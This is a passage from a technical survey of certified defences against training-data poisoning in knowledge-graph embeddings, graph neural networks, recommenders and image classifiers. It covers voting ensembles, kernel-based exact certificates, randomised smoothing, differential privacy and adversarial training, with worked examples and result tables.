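As with bagging, a valid certificate requires a lead of more than twice the share of subgraphs that the attacker's triples can reach. At p = 0.7, even one planted triple would require a lead of more than 140% of the votes, which is impossible. Guo recommends keeping 70% to 90% of triples, a range in which vote counts alone cannot certify an answer against even one planted triple.

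The thesis reports that the ensemble reduced an attack's success rate against TransE from 92.3% to 8.7%, and that an adaptive attack with 50 changes succeeded 14.3% of the time. The method may therefore be useful even without a certificate. However, a reduction this large is surprising because each subgraph still contains most of the planted triples. Experimental resistance to 50 changes is also not evidence for the theorem, which certifies robustness to a single change.

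No other certificate against poisoned triples in an embedding model appears to have been published by early December 2026. *Robust Knowledge Graph Embedding via Denoising* (Song, Ma and colleagues, 2025) offers a certified measure of robustness, but for changes made directly to the learned vectors.

### Voting for a list of answers

A sound certificate could come from disjoint partitions and the counting argument behind DPA. The derivation here is an illustration, not a published result.

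Each of k base models lists its N highest-scoring tails for a query, and each place on a list counts as one vote. The ensemble returns the N entities with the most votes. Let v be the number of votes for some entity, and w the N-th highest number of votes among its rivals. If each change to the data alters at most one base model, the entity stays in the top N under any r changes as long as

v − w > 2r.

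The proof has four steps.

1. The attacker can alter at most r lists, so the entity keeps at least v − r votes.
2. No rival gains more than r votes, so a rival that started with w votes or fewer ends with at most w + r.
3. The condition makes w + r smaller than v − r, so none of those rivals can catch up.
4. At most N − 1 rivals started with more than w votes. Even if they all finish ahead, the entity is still in the top N.

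Suppose 50 models each list three tails for (Marie Curie, livedIn, ?), which makes 150 votes. Paris gets 44, Warsaw 38, London 21, Kraków 15, Berlin 12 and Vienna 9, and the remaining 11 go to other places.

| Entity in the top three | Votes (v) | Third-highest rival (w) | Changes it is certain to survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 44 | 15 | 14 |
| Warsaw | 38 | 15 | 11 |
| London | 21 | 15 | 2 |

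Warsaw leads Kraków by 23 votes, and 11 is the largest r for which 2r is below 23. With 12 altered models, Warsaw could fall to 26 votes and Kraków could rise to 27. If London also gained enough votes, Warsaw would drop to fourth place.

A place in the top three is much easier to certify than first place. Paris leads Warsaw by only six votes, so it is certain to stay first only if there are at most two changes. Filtering also affects the certificate. If Warsaw is the test answer and the evaluator removes Paris from the final count as another known answer, the third-highest rival becomes Berlin with 12 votes, and Warsaw's certificate rises from 11 changes to 12.

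The same reasoning applies if an attacker cares more about promoting a false answer than removing a true one. An entity outside the top N with u votes stays outside if x − u > 2r, where x is the number of votes for the entity in N-th place. London is third with 21 votes, so Berlin is certain to stay out of the top three under four changes and Kraków under two.

The natural summary measure would be certified Hits@N, the share of test queries whose correct answer is in the top N and guaranteed to stay there. It does not certify the answer's rank within the top N, so it does not give a certified MRR.

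### What to fix before the split

The proof assumes that changing a triple alters at most one base model. The general theorem of Gosch and colleagues allows this for linked data, provided a triple's partition depends only on the triple itself and data the attacker cannot change. Ordinary training code for embeddings can break this separation in several places, so the defender has to settle the following in advance.

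- The lists of entities and relations must come from a trusted source. If the code builds them from the training triples, a planted triple that mentions a new entity can renumber the others and change their random starting vectors in every partition. With fixed lists, the defender discards triples that mention unlisted names.
- The hash must use permanent identifiers and, as in DPA, the defender must sort each partition and fix its random seed. For embeddings, the seed also determines the choice of false examples.
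- Hyperparameters, such as the length of the vectors and the number of training passes, must not depend on the full graph. If the defender tunes them on validation triples that an attacker can edit, one edit can affect every base model.
- When the code creates false examples, it must check only its own partition for true triples. A check against the whole graph would let a planted triple change the false examples in other partitions.
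- Inverse triples must come after the split. Many training programs add a reversed copy of each fact, such as (Paris, livedIn-inverse, Marie Curie). If they do this first, the original and the copy may hash to different partitions. One planted fact would then alter two models, which roughly halves the certificate.
- Any cleaning that looks at the whole graph must use trusted data. For example, a program might remove relations that look like the reverse of other relations. An attacker could add triples that make a useful relation look redundant, and the program would remove it from every partition.

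### Where each triple goes

The defender can hash the whole triple, hash only its head entity, or give each data source its own partition. The choice determines how many base models a given edit can alter.

| Change | Hash of the triple | Hash of the head | One partition per source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One triple added or deleted | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tail of one triple replaced | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Head of one triple replaced | 2 | 2 | 1 |
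| m triples with the same head added or deleted | up to m | 1 | 1 if they share a source |
| Everything from one source changed | up to k | up to k | 1 |

A defender can leave the tail out of the hash, just as Levine and Feizi left out the labels for images. Changing Marie Curie's birthplace from Warsaw to London then affects one partition instead of two. The vandalism of her encyclopedia entry, which added or deleted five triples in all, would alter up to five models if the whole triple were hashed, but only one if just the head were hashed. The certificate does not give the same protection to triples in which an entity is the tail, because those triples belong to the partitions of other heads.

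Hashing by head works poorly for embedding models because it puts all the triples with Marie Curie as head in one partition. With k = 50, the other 49 models can learn her vector only from triples in which she is the tail. If a partition has none, its model leaves her vector near the random starting point, apart from any adjustments from false examples. A query about where she lived would then get one informed vote and many that are close to guesses. Hashing by triple spreads her facts across the models, so several can learn something about her.

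Hashing the head and relation together is a compromise. Replacing a triple's tail still alters only one model, and facts about a person's homes, prizes and employers can go to different partitions. But all the person's known homes still go to the same partition.

Giving each source its own partition is the right choice if the main concern is a dishonest source, as long as the attacker cannot forge the record of where a triple came from. If two sources report the same fact, two models learn it. With ten sources, the voting rule certifies robustness to at most four corrupted sources, even if all ten models list the right answer and its strongest relevant rival gets no votes. If one source copies from another, corrupting the original can alter both partitions, so the defender should treat the two as one source.

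### How few triples each model gets

Each triple mentions two entities, so the average number of appearances per entity is twice the number of triples divided by the number of entities. From the counts that Sapkota and colleagues list, this average is 37.4 for FB15k-237 and 4.2 for WN18RR. Splitting FB15k-237 into 50 partitions leaves an average of 0.75 appearances per entity in each partition, and WN18RR falls to 0.42 even with ten partitions.

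Because of this shortage, many base models have never trained on the entity in question. If a hash assigns triples to partitions at random, an average partition lacks at least 47% of the entities in FB15k-237 with k = 50, and at least 64% of those in WN18RR with k = 10. The true figures are probably higher, because popular entities take up a disproportionate share of the triples.

A correct prediction usually requires information about both the head and the tail. For two entities that each appear an average number of times in FB15k-237, only about 14 of the 50 models would have trained on both. If all 14 listed the right tail, no other model did, and w were only 1, the certificate would cover six changes. But w would probably be larger. A model without information about Marie Curie can still learn that Paris and London are common answers to livedIn, so such models' votes would tend to go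 to a few popular places.

As a rough guide, suppose a model needs an average entity to appear five times to learn a useful vector for it. This assumption helps show the difference between a graph's size and how many usable parts it can be split into. The last column gives the largest poisoning budget that a unanimous vote could certify.

| Graph | Appearances per entity | Partitions with five appearances each | Largest budget |
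|---|---|---|---|
| Kinship (family relationships) | 164.3 | 32 | 15 |
| UMLS | 77.3 | 15 | 7 |
| FB15k-237 | 37.4 | 7 | 3 |
| YAGO3-10 | 17.5 | 3 | 1 |
| WN18RR | 4.2 | None | None |

YAGO3-10 has over a million triples, but few for each of its 123,182 entities. Kinship has only 8,544 triples, but because it has just 104 entities, it could support ten times as many partitions.

Some predictions cannot be certified by any method. If a model answers (A, similarTo, B) correctly only because the training data contain (B, similarTo, A), deleting that triple changes the answer, so a certificate against one deletion would be false. In a split graph, only one base model trains on the reversed triple, so the ensemble will probably miss the answer even without an attack. Hashing by entity pair would keep related triples together, but the right answer would still get only one vote based on the relevant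 triple.

One possible remedy is to add predicted triples inside each partition, much as ST-GPA adds predicted labels and edges. A more direct one is to divide only the triples an attacker can change. If a defender trusts 80% of FB15k-237 and splits the rest among 50 models, each model trains on 217,692 trusted triples and about 1,088 untrusted ones, and an average entity appears about 30 times in that model's training data. Gosch and colleagues' theorem allows this because every base model may use trusted data.

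Instead of using an ensemble, the defender can then train one model on the trusted triples alone. Untrusted triples cannot affect this model, so it serves as a baseline, like the structure-free model for graph neural networks. The ensemble is worth using only if its certified Hits@N is higher than the single model's ordinary Hits@N.

Even without trusted data, counting is a strong baseline for some relations. A program could answer every livedIn query with the N places that appear most often as tails of that relation. If Paris appears 900 times and the N-th most common other place appears 300 times, Paris stays on the list under any 599 additions or deletions, since each changes one count by one. By comparison, a split of FB15k-237 into 50 partitions can certify at most 24 changes. An embedding ensemble should have to beat the counting program on a relation such as nationality, but the program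 is useless for relations with many different answers because it ignores the person in the query.

### Proven results for lists and sets

The closest published certificate for ranked lists comes from recommender systems. *PORE* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2023) considers an attacker who creates fake users and gives them any ratings. A rating resembles a triple such as (user, rated, film), so a fake user is like a new head entity with an unlimited number of facts.

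PORE trains each base recommender on a random sample of users. Each base recommender lists a few items for every user in its sample, and the ensemble returns the N items with the most votes. The certificate gives the minimum number of a user's N recommendations that will remain after an attacker adds a given number of fake users. It can also give the minimum number of items on the list that the user really likes, which puts a lower bound on the accuracy of the recommendations.

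For MovieLens-100k, a set of film ratings from 943 users, PORE's default sample is 200 users. One fake user would therefore appear in about 21% of samples, and at least one of three fake users in about 51%. Each genuine user also appears in only about 21% of samples, and a base recommender recommends nothing to users outside its sample. PORE trains 100,000 base recommenders by default, so more than 20,000 still vote on each user's list. With disjoint groups of users, only one recommender would vote on each list, the same problem that hashing by head causes for triples. Overlapping samples avoid this problem but require more training and add a small chance that the certificate is wrong.

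PORE also uses the fact that each list has a fixed length. Suppose 50 models each vote for one tail and the ensemble returns the top three. Paris has 20 votes, Warsaw 15, London 5 and Kraków 4, and no other place has more than three. The simple rule compares Warsaw with Kraków and certifies five changes. But to push Warsaw out, the attacker must bring both London and Kraków level with it, and each altered model casts only one vote. After six changes, Warsaw still has at least nine votes, while London and Kraków have at most 15 between them, too few for both to reach nine. The certificate therefore covers six changes. PORE applies a probabilistic version of this argument.

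Treating items together can give much stronger guarantees. On MovieLens-10M, a certificate adapted from bagging, which treated each item separately, guaranteed nothing against even one fake user, while PORE still gave non-zero guarantees with 1,000 base recommenders. On the smallest dataset, without an attack, the ensemble was about as accurate as a single recommender of the same type, with 33.3% of its top ten recommendations matching users' held-out ratings, compared with 33.1% for the single recommender.

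Jia and colleagues cover only added users, not changes to genuine accounts. They also don't cover attacks that promote a chosen item, which they leave to future work. If seven of ten recommendations are guaranteed to remain, an attacker's product could still take one of the other three places. Certifying that a false answer stays out of the list requires a separate condition, like the one for Berlin and Kraków.

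Fixed-length lists also suit some queries badly, since one person may have lived in one city and another in six. Conformal prediction returns a set whose size varies. On clean data, it guarantees that the set contains the right answer with a chosen probability, such as 90%. It sets a threshold using calibration examples, which are labelled and kept out of training. If about 90% of their correct labels score at least 0.3, the set for a new input contains every class that scores at least 0.3.

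An attacker can poison the training data to change the scores, or the calibration data to change the threshold. *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning* (Scholten and Günnemann, 2024) defends against both by splitting each dataset. The method trains base models on separate partitions of the training data and scores each class by its share of their votes. It also divides the calibration data, builds one prediction set from each part, and keeps the classes that appear in enough of the sets. A certificate can guarantee that no attack within the budget removes a class from the final set, that none adds one, or both.

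The table gives results for CIFAR-10, with a target of 90% for containing the right answer.

| Poisoned data | Partitions | Poisoned examples | Sets certain not to lose a class | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 22 | 4 | over 93% | 0.94 |
| Training | 100 | 4 | over 34% | 3.18 |
| Both | 100 training, 40 calibration | 3 of each | over 31% | 3.41 |

Training attacks are harder to resist because an altered vote can change both the threshold and the new input's scores. The split also makes the answers less precise, as each set contains more than three of the ten classes on average.

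All the experiments use images, and two of the method's assumptions may fail for triples. The 90% guarantee requires calibration and test examples to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A random split of known facts satisfies this, but users ask about missing facts, which may differ systematically from recorded ones.

The scoring rule may also need to change. Scholten and Günnemann found that raw vote shares made the prediction sets too large, so they raise e to the power of each share and divide by the total over all classes. With ten classes, the total ranges from about 11.05 when votes are evenly spread to 11.72 when they are unanimous, so the division lowers scores slightly when the models agree. With the 14,541 entities of FB15k-237, the total varies by less than 0.01%, so the division would have almost no effect and link prediction would need another way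 to keep the sets small.

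## Certifying without splitting the data

Splitting a graph often leaves each base model with too little to learn from. The alternative is to train one model on all the data and bound the effect of poisoning directly. According to a survey in Gosch and colleagues' 2024 paper, researchers had done this before 2024 for decision trees, nearest-neighbour methods and naive Bayes classifiers, but not for neural networks.

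### Very wide networks

There is usually no formula for the model that a neural network's training will produce. An infinitely wide network is an exception, because its training depends only on a fixed table of similarities between data points, the neural tangent kernel. The entry for nodes i and j is

Q_ij = E[⟨∇f(i), ∇f(j)⟩].

Here ∇f(i) is the gradient of the network's output for node i with respect to the network's weights, ⟨ , ⟩ is the dot product, and E is an average over random starting weights. When an entry is large, a training step that raises the output for one node also raises it for the other. In a GNN the entries depend on both features and edges, so two papers with similar neighbours can have a large entry even if their texts differ.

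Suppose the network trains with a soft-margin loss, which penalises outputs on the wrong side of zero or too close to it. The result is then identical to a support vector machine (SVM) with this kernel. If the two classes are +1 and −1, the prediction for node t is the sign of

Σ y_i α_i Q_ti,

summed over the labelled nodes. Here y_i is a node's label and α_i is a weight between 0 and a constant C, which training chooses. Each labelled node in effect votes for its own class, and its vote counts for more if it is similar to t.

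A flipped label changes y and, through retraining, the weights α, but not the kernel. Altered features or edges change the kernel, but neither of the kernel-based certificates for GNNs covers altered edges.

### Flipped labels

In *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*, Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024) used this equivalence to build LabelCert, which certifies one node's prediction in four steps.

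1. Write the attack as a two-level problem. The attacker flips at most r labels to push the node's score as far as possible towards the other class, and the SVM then trains on those labels.
2. Replace the training with its optimality conditions. SVM training is a convex problem, so the weights are optimal exactly when they satisfy a known list of equations and inequalities. This leaves a single-level problem.
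3. Remove the products of variables. The conditions contain terms such as ỹα, a label times a weight. Because ỹ can only be +1 or −1 and α lies between 0 and C, a few linear inequalities can force a new variable z to equal α in the first case and −α in the second.
4. Give the resulting mixed-integer linear program to a standard solver, which finds the worst possible score.

None of these steps is an approximation, so the answer is exact. If the worst score keeps its original sign, no attack within the budget can change the prediction. If the sign changes, the solver has found an attack that works. A voting certificate can prove only the first case, because a prediction it fails to certify may still be safe.

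Sabanayagam and colleagues applied the method to infinitely wide GNNs. Their results for CiteSeer, with 20 labels in each of six classes, show that a single label can matter a lot. SGC is a GCN without the nonlinear function between its layers.

| Flipped labels (of 120) | Certified accuracy, GCN | Certified accuracy, SGC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.0% | 65.3% |
| 1 | 10.7% | 35.3% |
| 2 | 0% | 9.3% |
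| 3 | 0% | 0.7% |

Because the certificate is exact, the drop from 66.0% to 10.7% reflects real vulnerability rather than a weak proof. For more than half of the test nodes, an attacker could change a correct prediction by flipping a single label, though not necessarily the same label for each node.

On a two-class version of Cora-ML with 20 labels, the certified accuracy against one flip was 79.1% for APPNP, 52.8% for GraphSAGE (another common GNN) and 22.7% for an MLP. The ranking depended on the dataset. A GCN with skip connections, which feed the input features into later layers, was the most robust model on two-class CiteSeer, and SGC was the most robust on artificial graphs. Adding layers to networks with skip connections made little difference or reduced robustness.

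In these figures, the attacker can choose a different set of flips for each test node. Sabanayagam and colleagues also wrote a second program that finds the largest number of test predictions a single attack can change. The table gives the share of predictions that remain unchanged, whether right or wrong, for a GCN on two-class Cora-ML, based on random samples of 50 test nodes.

| Flipped labels (of 20) | Predictions certain to survive a single attack |
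|---|---|
| 1 | 86.4% |
| 2 | 55.6% |
| 3 | 46.8% |
| 4 | 43.6% |
| 5 | 43.6% |
| 6 | 41.6% |
| 10 | 8.4% |

At four flips, the node-by-node method certified no predictions for any of the GNNs, yet a single attack leaves over 40% of them unchanged. The flat stretch between three and six flips appeared for most models and datasets, and Sabanayagam and colleagues say its cause is unclear. The best attack with a few flips may push every node towards the same class. Nodes already in that class would then keep their predictions until the attacker had enough flips to corrupt the other class's labels too.

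### LabelCert and ST-GPA compared

Gosch and colleagues (2026) compared LabelCert with ST-GPA, their voting ensemble that uses predicted labels, on two-class Cora-ML. The table gives certified accuracy with standard deviations.

| Method | 5% of labels flipped | 10% of labels flipped |
|---|---|---|
| LabelCert | 68.7% ± 6.8 | 32.6% ± 2.0 |
| ST-GPA | 66.5% ± 17.8 | 36.2% ± 1.4 |

LabelCert can lose to ST-GPA even though its certificate is exact, because the certificate is exact only for one particular model. ST-GPA trains a different model, which may be more robust. The difference at 5% is well within the noise. With only 20 to 40 labels to split, the test also puts ST-GPA at a disadvantage, so a near-tie is a good result for voting.

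LabelCert cannot handle the larger datasets that ST-GPA can. Its program has three yes-or-no variables for each label, and the worst-case solving time grows exponentially with their number. Gosch and colleagues put the practical limit at 100 to 200 training labels, while their version of Cora-ML has 843. The number of nodes matters much less. The largest graph in LabelCert's experiments, a two-class version of the Wikipedia graph Wiki-CS, has 4,660 nodes and 72,806 edges, but only 20 labeled nodes.

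With two classes, certifying a node took seconds to minutes. The exact program was too slow for all seven classes of Cora-ML, so Sabanayagam and colleagues used a relaxed version that lets the attacker corrupt each class's classifier separately. The relaxation hardly weakened the certificates on CiteSeer. On Cora-ML, the relaxed version took about 20 minutes per node on two processors, so certifying the whole graph would take more than a month. The program for a single attack on all test nodes took 4.2 hours on average on two-class Cora-ML, and in rare cases three days.

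Network width also limits the guarantee. For a real network whose narrowest layer has w units, the output differs from the SVM's by at most a constant times ln(w)/√w, with a probability that approaches 1 as w grows. The ln(w)/√w factor is about 0.22 for a thousand units and 0.014 for a million, but nobody has worked out the constant for these networks, so a defender cannot check whether a given network is wide enough. The safe course is to deploy the SVM itself, whose guarantee is deterministic.

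### Altered node features

LabelCert builds on QPCert, a method introduced by Gosch and colleagues in 2024 that covers an attacker who rewrites node features. The defender names the nodes known to be clean. The attacker may move the features of every other node under consideration by a distance of up to δ, but may not change labels or edges. In the backdoor version, the attacker also alters the node being classified.

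Features enter the kernel through dot products between nodes, so limiting how far the attacker can move the features also limits how much the dot products can change. If two nodes have feature vectors of length 1 and the attacker can move each by up to 0.1, their dot product changes by at most 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.01 = 0.21. Gosch and colleagues use such bounds in the kernel's formula to compute a lower and upper bound for every entry. They then replace the SVM's training with its optimality conditions, as in LabelCert.

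The exact linearisation fails here because each product multiplies two continuous quantities, a weight and a kernel entry. QPCert instead allows each product to take any value between its bounds, even though no single set of altered features could produce all the worst values at once. Its certificates are valid, but it may fail to certify some safe predictions. When Gosch and colleagues attacked the same models, the gap between the attack's results and the certificate was small for small δ and grew with δ.

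Because QPCert assumes a limit on how far the attacker can change each node, it could certify a substantial share of predictions on two-class versions of Cora-ML and Wiki-CS even when the attacker could alter every labelled node. A certificate against arbitrary changes could not certify any predictions in that case, because the attacker could replace the whole training set.

With QPCert, GNNs can also beat an MLP when the attacker can alter only unlabelled nodes, which they failed to do with PGNNCert. With 10% of the unlabelled nodes on two-class Cora-ML open to attack, nearly all the GNNs had higher certified accuracy than the MLP for δ up to about 0.1, but the advantage disappeared for larger changes. Similarly, on artificial graphs, more links improved certified accuracy against small changes but reduced it against large ones, presumably because links also carry the false features to more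 nodes.

GraphSAGE and GIN had the lowest certified accuracy of the GNNs. Both add a node's own features to a combination of its neighbours' features (an average in GraphSAGE, a sum in GIN), instead of averaging them all together. QPCert's bounds are tighter for some architectures than for others, so comparisons between them need some caution. SGC may have done well partly because its kernel bounds are provably tight.

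Neither QPCert nor LabelCert applies directly to link prediction with knowledge-graph embeddings. Both require nodes with known features, which models such as TransE and DistMult lack. They also certify against changes to existing features or labels, whereas a planted triple adds a new training example.

### Looking inside the base models of an ensemble

The voting certificate assumes that one flipped label is enough to change any base model's vote. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) replaced that assumption with EnsembleCert, a method described in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*. For each partition, EnsembleCert calculates how many labels an attacker must flip to change the model's vote to each of the other classes. It then finds the combination of changed votes that would overturn the ensemble's result with the fewest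 label flips.

Suppose five models classify a photograph, and four vote for "cat" and one for "dog". An attacker has to switch two votes, so the ordinary certificate covers one flip. If switching the four "cat" models would take 3, 5, 6 and 9 flips, the smallest successful attack takes 3 + 5 = 8 flips, and the certificate covers seven. With more classes, the attacker may need fewer flips if some models move to a third class. Finding the smallest attack is then a version of the knapsack problem, solvable in time proportional to the square of the number of partitions.

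LabelCert would be far too slow to compute these numbers for image datasets. Mohgaonkar and colleagues found a shortcut, ScaLabelCert, which works if the SVM's constant C is small enough that C times the largest row sum of |Q_ij| is at most 1. Training then gives every example the maximum weight C, whatever the labels are. Retraining after an attack therefore changes no weights, and the prediction is the sign of Σ y_i Q_ti.

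The best attack flips the labels with the largest contributions first. Suppose five training examples contribute 5, 4, 3, 1 and −2 to the score, for a total of 11. Flipping a label reverses the sign of its contribution. Flipping the first leaves 11 − 10 = 1, and flipping the second as well leaves −7, so changing the prediction takes two flips. Sorting the contributions therefore gives an exact certificate, even for 50,000 labels.

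Mohgaonkar and colleagues tested the methods on MNIST, a version of MNIST with only 1s and 7s, and CIFAR-10, using image features learned without labels. The table shows results for networks trained with a squared-error loss, for which a similar kernel method works. Each figure is the number of flips at which half of the correctly classified test images are certain to stay correctly classified.

| Dataset | Partitions | Flips survived by half | Partitions | Flips survived by half |
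|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 219 | 1,000 | 173 |
| MNIST | 12 | 356 | 1,200 | 82 |

These results are for strong regularisation, which keeps the model from fitting individual labels closely. With very weak regularisation, more partitions helped. As partitions shrink, flipping one label becomes enough to change a base model, and EnsembleCert gives the same result as the ordinary certificate.

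A single model trained on all the data sometimes did better still. On the two-digit task, its certified accuracy was nearly 80% at a budget where the best ensemble's had fallen to zero. Mohgaonkar and colleagues' evidence suggests that partitioning can limit robustness when the base models are robust. On CIFAR-10, the single model certified some images against as many as 1,000 flips, while Levine and Feizi's ensemble of 1,000 models certified none beyond 500. But 500 is the most that any vote among 1,000 models can certify by counting alone, so part of the difference comes from that limit.

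A small C can reduce clean accuracy because it forces every training example to carry equal weight, so the model cannot concentrate on the difficult ones. Mohgaonkar and colleagues acknowledge that this may not give the best accuracy but describe the results as competitive. In their 2026 paper on graphs, Gosch and colleagues, two of whom also worked on EnsembleCert, say that the scaling comes at the expense of clean accuracy. The median in the table does not reflect such a loss because it excludes misclassified images.

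As of December 2026, nobody appears to have tested EnsembleCert or ScaLabelCert on graphs. Nothing in the mathematics rules it out, since flipping a label leaves a GNN's kernel unchanged, and the 843 labels of Cora-ML would be easy to sort. A large graph would be harder, as a full kernel for the 169,343 nodes of ogbn-arxiv has about 29 billion entries. EnsembleCert also could not use ST-GPA's base models directly, because a flipped label in ST-GPA changes the predicted labels in its partition, and the calculation would have to include those changes. With only about ten real labels per partition, the gain would probably be small anyway.

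EnsembleCert can also use certificates for networks of ordinary width, if they are available. Sosnin and colleagues (2025) proposed one that tracks a range for every weight during training that includes any value poisoning could produce. Mohgaonkar and colleagues point out that these ranges can become too wide to be useful after a few training steps, especially with several classes.

### Random deletions and repeated training

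Randomised smoothing doesn't require the defender to know how a model works. The defender deletes random parts of the training graph, trains a model on the rest, repeats this many times and takes the majority prediction. Like bagging, it relies on the attacker's records being absent from most training runs. *Node-Aware Bi-Smoothing* (Lai, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to fake nodes by randomly deleting both whole nodes and single edges. Gosch and colleagues note that the guarantee is probabilistic and does not cover flipped labels or changed edges between existing nodes.

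A simple calculation shows where such a guarantee comes from. Suppose the defender cuts all of a node's links with probability p_n and deletes each remaining link with probability p_e. An injected node with m links and no label has no effect on a training run if it loses all its links, which happens with probability

v = p_n + (1 − p_n)·p_e^m.

If there are r such nodes with no links between them, all of them are harmless in a share q = v^r of runs. Those runs are statistically identical to runs without an attack. At worst, the attacker controls all the others. If the winning class gets a share p_A of the votes without an attack and the runner-up gets p_B, the winner is safe when q·p_A > q·p_B + (1 − q), or

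p_A − p_B > (1 − q)/q.

The right-hand side reaches 1 when q is one half, so no lead is large enough if the injected nodes affect half of the runs. The table applies this condition to Cora-ML, which has 7,981 links, with five links per injected node.

| Nodes cut off | Other links deleted | Links left on average | Injected nodes a unanimous vote could withstand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 998 | 1 |
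| 50% | 80% | 399 | 1 |
| 70% | 80% | 144 | 3 |
| 90% | 80% | 16 | 9 |

Heavy deletion gives a stronger guarantee but removes almost all of the graph's links. A model trained with 16 links is close to an MLP, so the objection to PGNNCert on sparse citation graphs applies here too. The objection is weaker for denser graphs, where more links would remain.

As with bagging, the defender has to estimate the vote shares from a limited number of runs. One trained model can classify many random versions of the graph to defend against evasion, but defending against poisoning requires a separate training run for each version. In the last row, the winner needs a lead of more than 87 percentage points to certify a prediction against nine injected nodes. Establishing that lead with 99.9% confidence would take 104 runs if they all agreed, but about 2,500 if 5% of them disagreed.

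This much training is practical for small models. Based on timings from Gosch and colleagues, a plain GCN takes about 2.3 seconds to train on a Cora-ML partition and 13 seconds on one from ogbn-arxiv, so 2,500 runs would take about an hour and a half for Cora-ML and nine hours for ogbn-arxiv. All test nodes can share the same trained models.

*Collective Certified Robustness against Graph Injection Attacks* (Lai, Pan and colleagues, 2024) extends smoothing certificates to many nodes at once. Its reasoning resembles that of LabelCert's second program, in that the same injected nodes must damage every target using a limited number of links.

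Smoothing can sometimes be done without repeated training. Rosenfeld and colleagues (2020) developed a version against flipped labels that randomises the labels and uses linear classifiers, which are simple enough to give a deterministic guarantee. The method does not extend to neural networks.

### Differential privacy

Developers use differential privacy to stop a model from revealing whether a particular person's data were in its training set. They add noise during training so that no single record has much influence on the result. A training algorithm is ε-differentially private if changing one record multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε. Changing r records multiplies it by at most e^(rε), so the privacy guarantee also limits the effect of poisoning r records.

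Suppose a noisy training run gives class A with probability p_A and class B with probability p_B. After r changes, A still has a probability of at least e^(−rε)·p_A, and B has at most e^(rε)·p_B. Class A therefore remains more likely as long as

r < ln(p_A/p_B)/(2ε).

With probabilities of 90% and 10%, the guarantee covers ten changes if ε is 0.1, but only one if ε is 1. A smaller ε requires more noise, which usually lowers accuracy. Many practical algorithms also allow a small probability δ of exceeding the limit, which weakens the guarantee.

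Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019) established the connection between differential privacy and robustness to poisoning in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, and Liu and colleagues (2023) derived certificates that cover insertions and deletions. Gosch and colleagues class both methods as probabilistic and not applicable to node classification. Saxena, Schuchardt and colleagues (2026) address attacks on both the training data and the test input in *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy*.

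The noise is hard to keep small on graphs. One record in an ordinary dataset affects one term of the training loss, but one planted edge can change the vectors a GNN computes for many labelled nodes, and the noise has to be large enough to hide all those changes.

Knowledge-graph embeddings may be a better fit, because each triple has its own term in the loss. The false examples would need care, since a planted triple also changes which replacements count as false. If training were private with respect to single triples, the guarantee would extend to rankings. After r changes, the probability that a right answer appears in the top ten would be at least e^(−rε) times its original value, and the same bound would apply to the expected Hits@10 over a whole test set. With ε = 0.1, a clean Hits@10 of 40% could fall no lower than 24% after five changes, but the limit after 20 changes would be only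 5%. These limits are derived from the definition of privacy, not measured, and the noise might reduce the clean figure considerably.

### The methods side by side

The table lists the main certificates that do not split the data, and EnsembleCert, which applies kernel calculations to a split. For the kernel methods, "wide" refers to an infinitely wide network or an SVM with the same kernel.

| Method | What may be poisoned | Type of guarantee | Model restrictions | Largest graph tested |
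|---|---|---|---|---|
| QPCert | Node features, within a set distance | Deterministic, but may miss safe predictions | Wide networks, few labels | Two-class Wiki-CS, 4,660 nodes |
| LabelCert | Labels | Exact | Wide networks, at most 100–200 labels | Two-class Wiki-CS, 4,660 nodes |
| ScaLabelCert | Labels | Exact | Wide networks with strong regularisation | None (images only) |
| EnsembleCert | Labels | Deterministic with wide base models | Needs a certificate for each base model | None (images only) |
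| Node-aware bi-smoothing | Injected nodes and their links | Probabilistic | Any model that can be retrained many times | Citation graphs |
| Differential privacy (Ma and colleagues, Liu and colleagues) | Any records, up to a set number | Probabilistic | Training must add noise | None for node classification |

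## Adversarial training, denoising and filtering

The certificates for graphs and triples cover at most a few hundred changes, and often only a handful. Many researchers therefore settle for making a single model harder to mislead and measuring the result by experiment. They train the model on deliberately altered data, remove records that look false, or limit how confident the model can become about any one record. These methods need little computation and often raise accuracy on noisy data, but none of them guarantees a limit on what a poisoner can do.

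### Training against an attacker

In adversarial training, the defender attacks the model while it is still learning. The defender looks for weights θ that solve

min over θ of max over G̃ in B(G) of Σ ℓ(f_θ(G̃)_i, y_i),

where B(G) is the set of graphs within the attack budget of the training graph G, f_θ(G̃)_i is the model's prediction for labelled node i on an altered graph, and ℓ is the loss. The inner problem picks the altered graph that hurts the current model most. The outer problem adjusts the weights to do better on it.

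Nobody can search every graph in B(G), so in practice the two steps alternate. Gosch and colleagues (2023) ran 20 attack steps to find a harmful set of edge changes, trained the model once on the result, and then attacked the updated model again.

This objective is about evasion, and the defender starts from a graph assumed to be clean. Gosch and colleagues list eight earlier papers on adversarial training for GNNs, seven of which deal only with evasion.

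Much of the early success was also misleading. The earlier studies tested on nodes that were already in the training graph, so a model could appear robust by memorising the clean graph. Several also used self-training, in which a second model learns from a first model's predicted labels. Gosch and colleagues tested adversarial training and self-training separately for a GCN on Cora and found that self-training produced most of the robustness. Adversarial training alone sometimes made the model less robust. The first model was trained on the clean graph, so its labels gave the second model information about the clean test nodes.

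They then repeated the work with test nodes that joined the graph only after training. They also used a more flexible network, GPRGNN, which applies an MLP to each node's features and mixes the results from nodes zero to ten steps away. Training sets the weight for each distance, so the network can learn to give distant neighbours less weight or to ignore links altogether. The table gives results for CiteSeer. Soft-Median, an earlier defence, replaces the average over neighbours with something closer to a median.

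| Model | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified against three added edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | Ordinary | 72.0% | 45.3% | 1.7% |
| GCN | Adversarial | 71.8% | 56.2% | 12.4% |
| GPRGNN | Ordinary | 74.2% | 50.8% | 44.1% |
| GPRGNN | Adversarial | 73.7% | 70.1% | 69.1% |
| Soft-Median | Ordinary | 72.9% | 61.5% | 62.0% |

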